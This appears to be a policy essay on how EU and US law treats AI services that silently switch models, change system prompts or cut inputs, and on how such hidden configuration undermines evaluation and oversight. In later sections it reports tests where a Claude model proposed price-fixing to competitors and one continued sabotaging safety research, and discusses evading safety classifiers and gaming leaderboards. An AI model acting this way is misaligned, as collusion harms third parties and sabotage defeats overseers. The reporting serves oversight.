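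The European Commission also rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions or documentation, which is where companies disclose many model switches. If Article 50 did cover model names, OpenAI's help-page statement that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" would probably not satisfy it. The fine for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

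Another part of Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark must show that an AI produced the text, but need not identify which one. It may complicate audits, since the test by Gao and colleagues sometimes flagged a model only because its text carried a watermark.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The EU's enforcement provisions followed a year later, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna of the law firm WH Partners. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires different disclosures to different groups. Authorities can request technical documentation about training and testing. Developers must give companies that build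 on the model up-to-date information about its capabilities and limitations. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training. Developers of open-source models do not have to provide the first two unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a model's provider must give companies that build on the model. It includes the release date, the number of parameters and the maximum size of inputs, such as the length of the context window. A company that builds a contract-reading app would learn from this how much text the model can accept. If the app passes only the first 31 pages of a contract to the model, Article 53 does not require the company to tell its users.

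Article 13 is more relevant, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or lending, and it does not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment, it starts on 2 December 2027 for most of these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must give its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect it, and any changes the supplier has planned. A supplier of hiring software that planned to use a less accurate model at busy times would find it hard to leave this out, but the instructions go to the employer, not the job applicant.

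### Changing a digital service in the EU

European consumer law offers more protection against changed models. *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which member states apply through their own laws, covers digital content and services, including many for which people provide personal data instead of paying. A service must match its contract and have the features and performance that consumers can reasonably expect.

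Article 19 of the directive covers changes during a contract that go beyond keeping the service up to this standard. It applies to contracts made since 1 January 2022. A company may make such a change only if:

- the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it;
- the consumer pays nothing extra;
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days. Suppose a subscriber pays €240 for a year of access to a large model, and after five months the company replaces it with a much weaker one. A subscriber who leaves then should get back €140 for the remaining seven months. The right to leave does not apply if the company lets consumers keep the old version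 at no extra cost and that version still meets the standard.

How the directive applies to AI models depends largely on what counts as a change for the worse. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some subscribers lost the model they preferred, but OpenAI could point out that newer models scored higher on most tests. The directive requires harm to be assessed objectively, so a subscriber who could show that the new model failed at work the old one did well would have a better claim than one who missed the old model's warmth.

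Article 19 also fits lasting changes better than switches between messages. If a service included a router when the subscriber signed up, sending one question to a smaller model arguably does not change the service. Replacing every model behind the router would be easier to call a change.

The legal article *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) distinguishes changes a company chooses to make from those that bring a service up to standard or keep it there. Anthropic's fix for the faulty token-picking software in Claude was of the second kind, so it did not need a contract clause. But subscribers could argue that the service was below standard while the fault lasted. For a continuous service, the directive makes the company prove that it met the standard during the contract. This helps users, who don't have access to the company's server logs.

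The European Commission points to two further directives. One requires companies to describe a service's main characteristics before a consumer signs up. The other, on unfair commercial practices, prohibits false statements and misleading omissions about those characteristics. The Commission writes that the use of AI may itself be a characteristic that companies must disclose. It does not say this about the particular model, but when a company charges more for a named model, the name is very likely a main characteristic of the service.

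Omitting information can break these rules. In 2020 the French consumer protection authority announced that Apple would pay a €25 million fine for not telling iPhone owners that software updates could slow down older phones. Apple's reason, preventing sudden shutdowns as batteries aged, was legitimate, but it still had to tell customers. An AI company that sent users to a weaker model for safety reasons without telling them could face the same argument. The comparison is imperfect because a slow phone affects everything its owner does with it, whereas a fallback to a weaker model may affect one answer in a thousand.

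These directives protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The developers who objected when DeepSeek planned to redirect V4 Pro were buying the model for their businesses, so they had to rely on their contracts with DeepSeek rather than Article 19.

### The US standard for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, and it normally presumes that express claims are material.

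The rule fits a reseller that charges for GPT-4o mini but delivers a small open-weight model. The model name is an express claim, and customers pay for the model named. A reseller could be responsible even if its supplier made the switch, because the rule doesn't require intent. The FTC would first have to find the seller, though, and Zhang and colleagues could not clearly identify who ran 15 of the 17 unofficial services they counted.

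Rerouting by a large AI company is a harder case. In February 2026, Codex users who selected GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes got GPT-5.2, and most of them saw no message about it. They could argue that OpenAI displayed one model while delivering another. OpenAI could reply that the switch affected a very small share of traffic, served a safety purpose and was mentioned in its documentation. The FTC has long held that fine print cannot correct a misleading headline claim, so the argument about documentation depends on where users would have looked.

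AT&T sold "unlimited" mobile data but slowed the connections of customers who used more than a certain amount in a month. The FTC alleged that AT&T had not made this clear enough, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $60 million to settle. An AI plan that advertises a named model but moves the subscriber to a smaller one after 160 messages is similar in some ways. The main difference is that OpenAI published its message limits and the switch to a smaller model. The AT&T settlement also doesn't establish how a court would have ruled.

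Anthropic's launch post probably created more legal risk than its failure to mention the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 in the app, because Anthropic told customers in the post that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Anthropic quickly reversed course, which left little reason to pursue the matter.

Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act. Many states let customers sue under their own laws against deceptive practices, but a customer who suspects a model switch still has to prove it, which is difficult to do with statistical tests.

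### What federal agencies must request

The US government has stricter rules for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in federal agencies, which requires the language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors may disclose a system prompt as one way of being open about such judgments.

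Under *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model or system cards, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the two unbiased AI principles. They must do this in every request for offers. The list does not include system prompts.

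A second, optional list covers cases in which an agency decides it needs to know more. It includes system-level instructions, especially on how the model should respond when the facts are uncertain or disputed, and the kinds of output that filters block. An agency can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model, such as a reseller, to disclose what it has added, such as its own system prompt, filters or further training. An agency buying Grok in February 2025 could have found the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump by requesting the system prompt, provided that xAI handed over the version in use.

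The memo is weaker on later changes. According to a footnote, agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. Neither list requires notice when a router or fallback changes which model answers, though an agency may ask about features that show where a model's output comes from. The rules exclude national security systems, and agencies should avoid demanding sensitive material such as model weights.

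Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) applies the memo to that agency's purchasing. Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies too little scrutiny to existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to those contracts only where practicable, though at the latest before extending them. The memo gives the public no right to read a system prompt, even when an agency obtains the full text.

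### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions. The biggest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

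Whether an unannounced update counts as a substantial modification under SB 53 is arguable. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o had new weights and behaved very differently, but OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle. SB 53 was not yet in force then, but a developer today could make the same mistake and publish nothing. A new system prompt or a change to a router is even less likely to qualify. The law is about catastrophic risk, so an update that makes a model's legal advice worse is mostly outside its scope.

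Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and some losses of control over a model. A routing error that gave Claude users bad answers for three weeks would not have to be reported.

Some other state laws, like Article 50, require services to disclose that they are AI. California requires this of companion chatbots if a reasonable person might otherwise take them for human, and Utah requires it in some commercial conversations when the customer asks. Neither law requires the service to name the model.

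The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, bears only indirectly on disclosure to users. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. None of these requires a company to notify users. An outside auditor might examine a safety router, since it is one of the controls on a deployed model, and find that it often reroutes harmless requests, but the auditor would report to the company's board.

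The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms for companies in much the same way in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Terms of service and voluntary practice

AI companies' terms of service usually reserve a broad right to change, limit or withdraw features. Such a clause can defeat a claim that the company broke the contract by replacing a model, but it does not permit the company to mislead customers about what they are buying, because consumer law applies whatever the contract contains. In the EU, a clause that lets a company alter a service's characteristics without a valid reason stated in the contract may be unfair and therefore not bind the consumer. For example, "We may change our models at any time" gives no reason. A clause such as "We may replace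 a model to fix security problems or when we can no longer run it reliably" would be safer for the company and more useful to the customer.

Business customers can negotiate their contracts. A hospital could require its supplier to use one model snapshot, give 90 days' notice before retiring it, and return an error instead of falling back to another model. A developer who pays by credit card normally has to accept the standard terms.

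Companies voluntarily disclose much of what users now learn, and their practices differ. Anthropic ties its newer model identifiers to snapshots and can record fallbacks as data, OpenAI publishes release notes and retirement dates, and DeepSeek keeps a change log. None of these companies was required to use a particular format, and a customer who uses all three has to learn three systems.

A voluntary promise can gain legal force once customers rely on it. After its reversal in June 2026, Anthropic promised that every flagged Fable 5 request would visibly fall back to another model. If it secretly made exceptions, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive claim. Altman's promise to give "plenty of notice" before withdrawing GPT-4o would be much harder to enforce, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the fifteen days OpenAI gave were plenty. Relying on promises has a weakness,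 because a cautious company may decide it is safer to promise nothing specific.

### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four cases. In each, a consumer pays $20 or €20 a month for an AI service that is not high-risk under the AI Act.

- **Fallback:** A safety filter sends one message to an older model than the one the consumer selected. A help page mentions that this can happen, but the screen does not.
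- **Cheaper model:** A reseller advertises GPT-5 and always answers with a small open-weight model.
- **System prompt:** The company adds an instruction to keep answers short and does not announce it.
- **Cut document:** The app drops the last eight pages of a 39-page contract and answers as if the model had read them all.

| Case | EU AI Act | EU consumer law | US deception law |
|---|---|---|---|
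| Safety fallback without notice | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable |
| Cheaper model under a paid name | Not covered | Disclosure clearly required | Disclosure clearly required |
| Changed system prompt | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered, unless it breaks a promise or hides advertising |
| Silently cut document | Not covered | Arguable | Arguable |

In the fallback case, the company's best argument is the help page, and the consumer's best argument is that the app offered a choice of model and then did not use the one chosen. The consumer's position would be much stronger if the app showed the selected model's name under an answer from the older one, because the company would then have made a false statement instead of leaving something out.

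Whether a company must disclose a change to its system prompt depends on what the new instruction does. An instruction to be brief probably wouldn't lead anyone to bring a claim unless it made the service noticeably worse. If the company told the chatbot to recommend products from businesses that paid for the recommendation, rules on hidden advertising in the EU and the United States would require disclosure. Political steering is harder to challenge legally. A user misled by Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump would have had to show that xAI had made a specific claim about Grok's neutrality and that the claim affected a purchase.

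The case of the cut document depends on how the app was advertised. If the advertising said "Ask anything about your whole contract", the app didn't do what the company claimed. "Helps you understand documents" is vaguer, and the company would probably add that its terms tell users to check the answers. The business owner who stood to lose $39,000 would be in a worse position than the consumer in the table, because she was using the app for her company and EU consumer law would generally not protect her.

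### Notices on each answer

Critics of hidden switching have mostly wanted services to show which model is answering, as Platformer recommended after the launch of GPT-5. A law could require a service to notify the customer of each request for which it does not use the model the customer selected or does not give that model all of the customer's text. Programs would receive the notice as a data field with a standard name.

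Disclosure would be technically easy for a large provider, because its software already has data on which model it called and how much text it cut. It is harder for a company at the end of a supply chain. For example, a bank cannot tell customers about a fallback if its reseller removes the field that reports it. A workable rule would therefore require each company to pass on the information it receives, and would hold the bank responsible only for displaying it.

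Too many notices could make people ignore all of them. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its guidelines on Article 50 and recommends matching notices to the context. For a user who sends 40 messages a day, a pop-up for every routing decision would appear 40 times a day. If the service overrides the user's own choice once in 200 messages, a pop-up only for overrides would appear about every five days. The service could show routine decisions in small print under the answer.

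Notices could also help people get past a safety filter, as Anthropic argued when it defended the hidden limit on Fable 5. One compromise is for a service to report only the number of switched messages at the end of each day. An attacker who had tried ten wordings would then not learn which had worked. But a student with a failing program would not learn of the problem until the end of the day, and still would not know which advice to distrust. If the service instead showed a notice with each switched message, naming the replacement model but not the reason, the student would know which advice to distrust, though the attacker could still tell that the filter had reacted. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept that risk for cybersecurity requests.

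### Incident reports and access for auditors

Per-request notices don't help with faults that the company has not noticed. For these, a law could require a public report after any fault that affected more than a set share of requests, giving the dates, the models involved and the symptoms. Anthropic's report on the 2025 faults in Claude contained most of this information.

The deadline would have to run from when the company discovered the problem, or should have, because Anthropic did not know about the first Claude fault for weeks. If a 15-day limit like California's had started on 29 August, when complaints rose sharply, it would have expired on 13 September, four days before Anthropic published its full report.

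Companies might respond to such a rule by looking less hard for faults, because they would only have to report the ones they found. Counting the reporting period from when a company should have known about a fault reduces this incentive but can lead to disputes about when that was. A reporting threshold of 1 percent of requests would have excluded the first weeks of the Claude misrouting, when 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected, even though the fault later reached 30 percent of Claude Code users. Counting affected users as well as requests would avoid this.

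System prompts should be handled differently, because companies have better reasons to keep them private. An auditor could read them in confidence, as a federal agency can under the optional list in the budget office's memo. The airline could then keep its refund limit secret while the auditor checked that the chatbot did not mislead passengers about their rights.

If 1,000 companies each changed their prompts twice a week, auditors would have about 104,000 versions a year to read. They could instead examine random samples and any version that drew complaints, and small companies could be exempt unless they gave medical, legal or financial advice. A collection of confidential prompts would attract thieves, so it would be safer to require companies to store every version themselves for a fixed period.

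Auditors would need to test the chatbot as well as read its instructions, since models do not always follow them. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial precedent for requiring a public explanation without the full text. According to the European Commission, it requires online platforms to explain the main factors that determine how they rank recommended content. A similar rule for AI services could require a company to publish the main factors its router considers, such as a question's difficulty, signs of distress or server load, but not the thresholds that would help someone evade it.

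## Whether hidden configuration weakens oversight of AI

An auditor who reads a system prompt or tests a chatbot learns about the system that was running that day. If the company changes it the next morning without telling anyone, the auditor's report may describe something customers can no longer use. On this view, hidden configuration weakens the oversight of AI as well as misleading customers. The argument has four steps:

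1. People who oversee AI rely largely on observing how it behaves.
2. An observation is evidence about a system only if people know which system produced it.
3. Companies can change the system behind a name without outsiders noticing.
4. Test results, incident reports and users' impressions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

Evaluators can study a model's internal activations as well as its behavior. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic examined the model's activations for signs that it knew it was being tested. But outsiders rarely have this access, and a finding about activations applies only to the weights that the researchers examined.

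### What has to stay the same

In ordinary computer security, people can usually tell which system a finding describes. An entry in the CVE catalog, a public list of security flaws, names the affected versions of a program, and users can check which version they have. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a hosted model's name does not identify a system in this way. In their view, the system is the weights and everything else that could materially affect the tested behavior, including the serving software and chips.

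In their notation, r(i; c) is the system that a person reaches through the name i in circumstances c, such as the date, country and account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim is "bound" if the name is stable over all the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound", because nobody can trace the name back to the system that the researchers tested.

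Suppose a laboratory reported in early April 2025 that GPT-4o seldom flattered its users. The report would imply that people using GPT-4o got the version the laboratory had tested. After OpenAI updated the model later that month, that was no longer true, although the finding still held for the tested version. Anyone who repeated the test would have got a different result, without knowing whether the laboratory had made a mistake, used another method or tested another model.

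Ristea and Mavroudis used OpenAI's "system_fingerprint" codes to look for such instability. They repeatedly sent the same prompt from one account, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, and got between 37 and 223 different codes for each model name. No code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of a model name's answers, so two answers picked at random would have had different codes at least four times out of five.

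A new code may reflect only a harmless change, so these results do not show that the names led to *materially* different systems, which is how Ristea and Mavroudis define instability. According to OpenAI's documentation, the general name "gpt-4o" pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. The name shared 121 codes with that snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which is what one would expect if OpenAI was serving the weights it named. But the experiment does show that outsiders cannot use the codes to confirm that a system has stayed the same. OpenAI has also marked the field containing the codes as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

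A test can remain useful evidence after an AI system changes, because the changed system often behaves much like the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim unsound if the name it relies on is not stable, which is too strict as a measure of evidence. Suppose a test leaves an evaluator 95 percent confident that a chatbot is suitable for schools, and she would be 70 percent confident in a changed version she had not tested. If there is a 10 percent chance that the provider has since made a material change, her confidence should fall to 92.5 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, it should fall to 80 percent. The test is still useful in both cases. But if the provider keeps changes secret, she does not know how likely a change is, so she must either retest on a fixed schedule or accept a risk she cannot estimate.

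### The Llama 4 that people voted for

One name can also refer to two systems at the same time. The website LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena and attributed it to an "experimental chat version".

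An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 had ranked second on LMArena, but the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). People could not download the experimental version. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons, in which that version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

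A developer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have relied on votes for a different model. The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had nearly the same score. Meta had disclosed the experimental version, but only in a phrase readers of the ranking could easily miss.

Testers also complained that Maverick did worse on other platforms than its ranking suggested. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed hosts that had not finished adjusting their software. He may have been partly right, since a tester who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the model or the host was responsible. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a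 researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had barely been involved with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may not be first-hand.

Private testing also makes a ranking harder to interpret, because a provider can test many variants and pick the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tried 27 unnamed variants on LMArena's main ranking in the month before the release. If 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved each score by about 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for. This answers a charge of favoritism but does not remove the advantage of picking the best score. Collecting new votes after the release removes it, and the site now marks scores from earlier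 votes as preliminary until it has collected new ones.

LMArena could resolve the confusion within a week by testing the released model itself, because Meta had published Maverick's weights. For models tested before their release, it now relies partly on providers' promises. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a provider that wants an early place in the ranking to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public one. The same rules let providers choose a system prompt for tests of public models, so voters and customers could still have used different systems. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the rules, omits that permission but does not prohibit the practice.

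### The Claude that Anthropic tested

In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic specified whether it had run each test on Mythos 5, which lacked the new safeguards, or on the public Fable 5.

| Question | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can it write a working exploit for parts of the Firefox browser? | Mythos 5 | In 88.4% of trials (Opus 4.8: 8.8%) |
| Does it help with harmful requests? | Mythos 5 | In 2.9% of cases |
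| Does it help with harmful requests? | Fable 5 without a system prompt | In 3.1% of cases |
| Does it help with harmful requests? | Fable 5 with the Claude app's system prompt | In 1.5% of cases |
| Can contestants get past the cybersecurity safeguards? | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Twice in about 100,000 attempts, each time for a single task |

The results for Mythos 5 show what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards or stole the weights. A government judging the worst case needs these figures. They describe an ordinary customer's experience only when no safeguard activates and the system prompt has little effect.

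The tests of Fable 5 are closer to what the public gets, but they can go out of date sooner. Adding the app's system prompt roughly halved the share of harmful requests that Fable 5 helped with, although the weights stayed the same. Anthropic calls these results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models. Companies that build on Fable 5 with their own prompts cannot assume that either figure applies to them. System prompts do not always help. In long conversations about child safety, the older Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 92 percent of the time without the app's prompt and 85 percent with it.

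Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5 on its tests of cyberattack skills. It inferred that Fable 5 would do about as well as Opus 4.8, because the classifiers that trigger a switch to Opus 4.8 reacted in nearly every test. On ExploitBench, in which models attack software from the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5, the stronger model, could therefore have done part of the work before the switch. A score for the two models working in sequence would have been better evidence.

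Most of Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior also used Mythos 5. Anthropic ran about 2,900 simulated sessions with that model and about 440 shorter ones with Fable 5's safeguards on. In more than half of the Fable 5 conversations, requests fell back to Opus 4.8, so the Fable 5 results partly describe that older model.

Visible fallbacks helped readers interpret a test in which the company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending machine business. Fable 5 proposed price-fixing to its competitors. Anthropic could report that no request had fallen back to Opus 4.8, so the behavior came from the weights that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. If Anthropic had hidden its fallbacks, Andon Labs could not have ruled out that Opus 4.8 had made the proposal.

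### What four overseers can conclude

Outside evaluators often test a version of a model that the public never uses. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 by placing it partway through a task in which an AI was already sabotaging safety research. The model continued the sabotage 14 percent of the time, compared with 1 or 2 percent for three other Claude models. Readers can apply this figure to Fable 5 only if they assume that later training did not change the tendency and that the safeguards would not have intervened.

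A more basic problem for evaluators without special access is that a model's test results can depend on how they reach it. Suppose one laboratory sends 1,000 harmful requests to Fable 5 through the programming interface and another sends them through the Claude app. At the rates Anthropic reported, the first would get about 31 harmful answers and the second about 15. If both laboratories reported only that they had tested "Fable 5", readers might conclude that one of them had done careless work.

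A regulator investigating harm from an AI system has to establish which version was running when the harm occurred. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version fixed the problem, and that this effectively broke the audit trail.

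That conclusion goes too far. The only source cited for the case is a Commission press release, and investigators may get xAI's internal records. The images are also evidence that the service produced them, whichever version was running. The regulator does need the version history to establish when the problem began, which change caused it, and whether the repair reached everyone. Even if the repaired service refuses when officials test it from Brussels, users in another country may still be getting the old version.

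A business that has tested a model for a task needs to know when its results no longer apply. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 400 old claims and finds 4 mistakes, or 1 percent. The provider then changes the model without notice, and the rate rises to 3 percent. If the insurer knew about the change, it could run the 400 claims again, find about 12 mistakes, and stop using the model that day. The insurer would have the same problem if it bought the same model through another company, because its test does not cover that company's servers. For example, the misrouting that affected Claude in 2025 was far more common on Anthropic's own service than on Amazon's.

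An ordinary user relies on experience. If she has checked 50 answers and found no mistakes, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 6 percent of such answers are wrong. If a usage limit then moves her to a smaller model, she can infer much less from those 50 answers about the next one. She may trust a wrong answer about a medicine because of the larger model's good record.

### Reliable results instead of model names

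Most people want a chatbot to be right and do not care what the model is called. Someone who asks for a soup recipe would learn almost nothing from being told that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote it. This is a good argument that not every user needs a full technical record of every answer.

But users can ignore such details only if someone else keeps track of them. Airline passengers do not need an engine's serial number, because mechanics and accident investigators have it. If a provider promises reliable results without identifying the system, outside evaluators and regulators have to take the promise on trust. The user with the question about medicine also needs to be told that a smaller model answered, though not its name, so that she knows to check the answer.

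### Testing the whole service repeatedly

Evaluators could test the service as customers receive it, including the router and filters, and keep testing as it changes. They would not need to identify each part. This works well for detecting frequent, measurable mistakes and for businesses that can check their own results.

Detecting the change this way takes time, however. Suppose the insurer processes 200 claims a day and checks 20 of them by hand. After ten days at the higher error rate, its staff would expect to have found 6 mistakes instead of 2 among the 200 claims they checked. If they raise an alarm at 5, they have about a 72 percent chance of catching the change by then. Over those ten days, the model will have made about 40 more mistakes than it would have made at the old rate.

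A test of the whole service can also mislead if the mix of models changes. If a router sends 90 percent of requests to a large model that is wrong 1 percent of the time and 10 percent to a smaller model that is wrong 6 percent of the time, 1.5 percent of answers are wrong overall. If the smaller model's share rises to 40 percent at busy times, the error rate doubles to 3 percent, and a test run at a quiet hour would miss the increase.

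Ristea and Mavroudis suggest a defense against providers that prepare for known tests. Auditors would publish some of their questions so that others could repeat the check. They would keep the rest private and replace them regularly. If only the answers to the private questions changed, the auditors would suspect that the provider had tuned the service to the public ones.

Monitoring helps the regulator least, because nobody can go back and test the service as it was last December. Old test results may show when its behavior changed, but only if someone was already testing that behavior.

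### Secrecy that protects safeguards

Notices about a filter can help attackers find wording that gets past it. That justifies keeping the filter's rules and thresholds secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide the fact that the filter has changed. If a company discloses that version 13 replaced version 12 on Tuesday, evaluators learn that Monday's results may be out of date, and attackers gain little.

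Hiding the effect on individual answers harms oversight more. For example, a laboratory measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would probably have triggered the hidden limit that Anthropic first applied, and might have underestimated this risk. Its figures would have been right for the public version, but would have understated how much the model could speed up the work of anyone who stole the weights or bypassed the classifier.

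### Telling only the auditors

A company could instead disclose everything to auditors in confidence. This can produce useful public findings, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic. Anthropic gave the institute early versions of Mythos 5, the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and token probabilities that ordinary customers could not get. The institute used the probabilities to make its test scenarios more realistic, and Anthropic published the institute's conclusions, including unfavorable ones.

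Such access can meet most of a regulator's needs if it includes past versions and logs. It helps researchers without access less, because they cannot check the auditor's work. Access also has to continue after release. For example, Fable 5 later returned with a new classifier, so the institute's findings on the launch safeguards did not automatically carry over.

How useful a confidential audit is to businesses and users depends on whether they can match its findings to the service they use. They could do this if the auditor published a hash of the system it examined and each answer came with a trustworthy record to compare with that hash. Without such a record, an insurer using the service may know that an auditor approved a model in June but not whether it is buying the same system in December.
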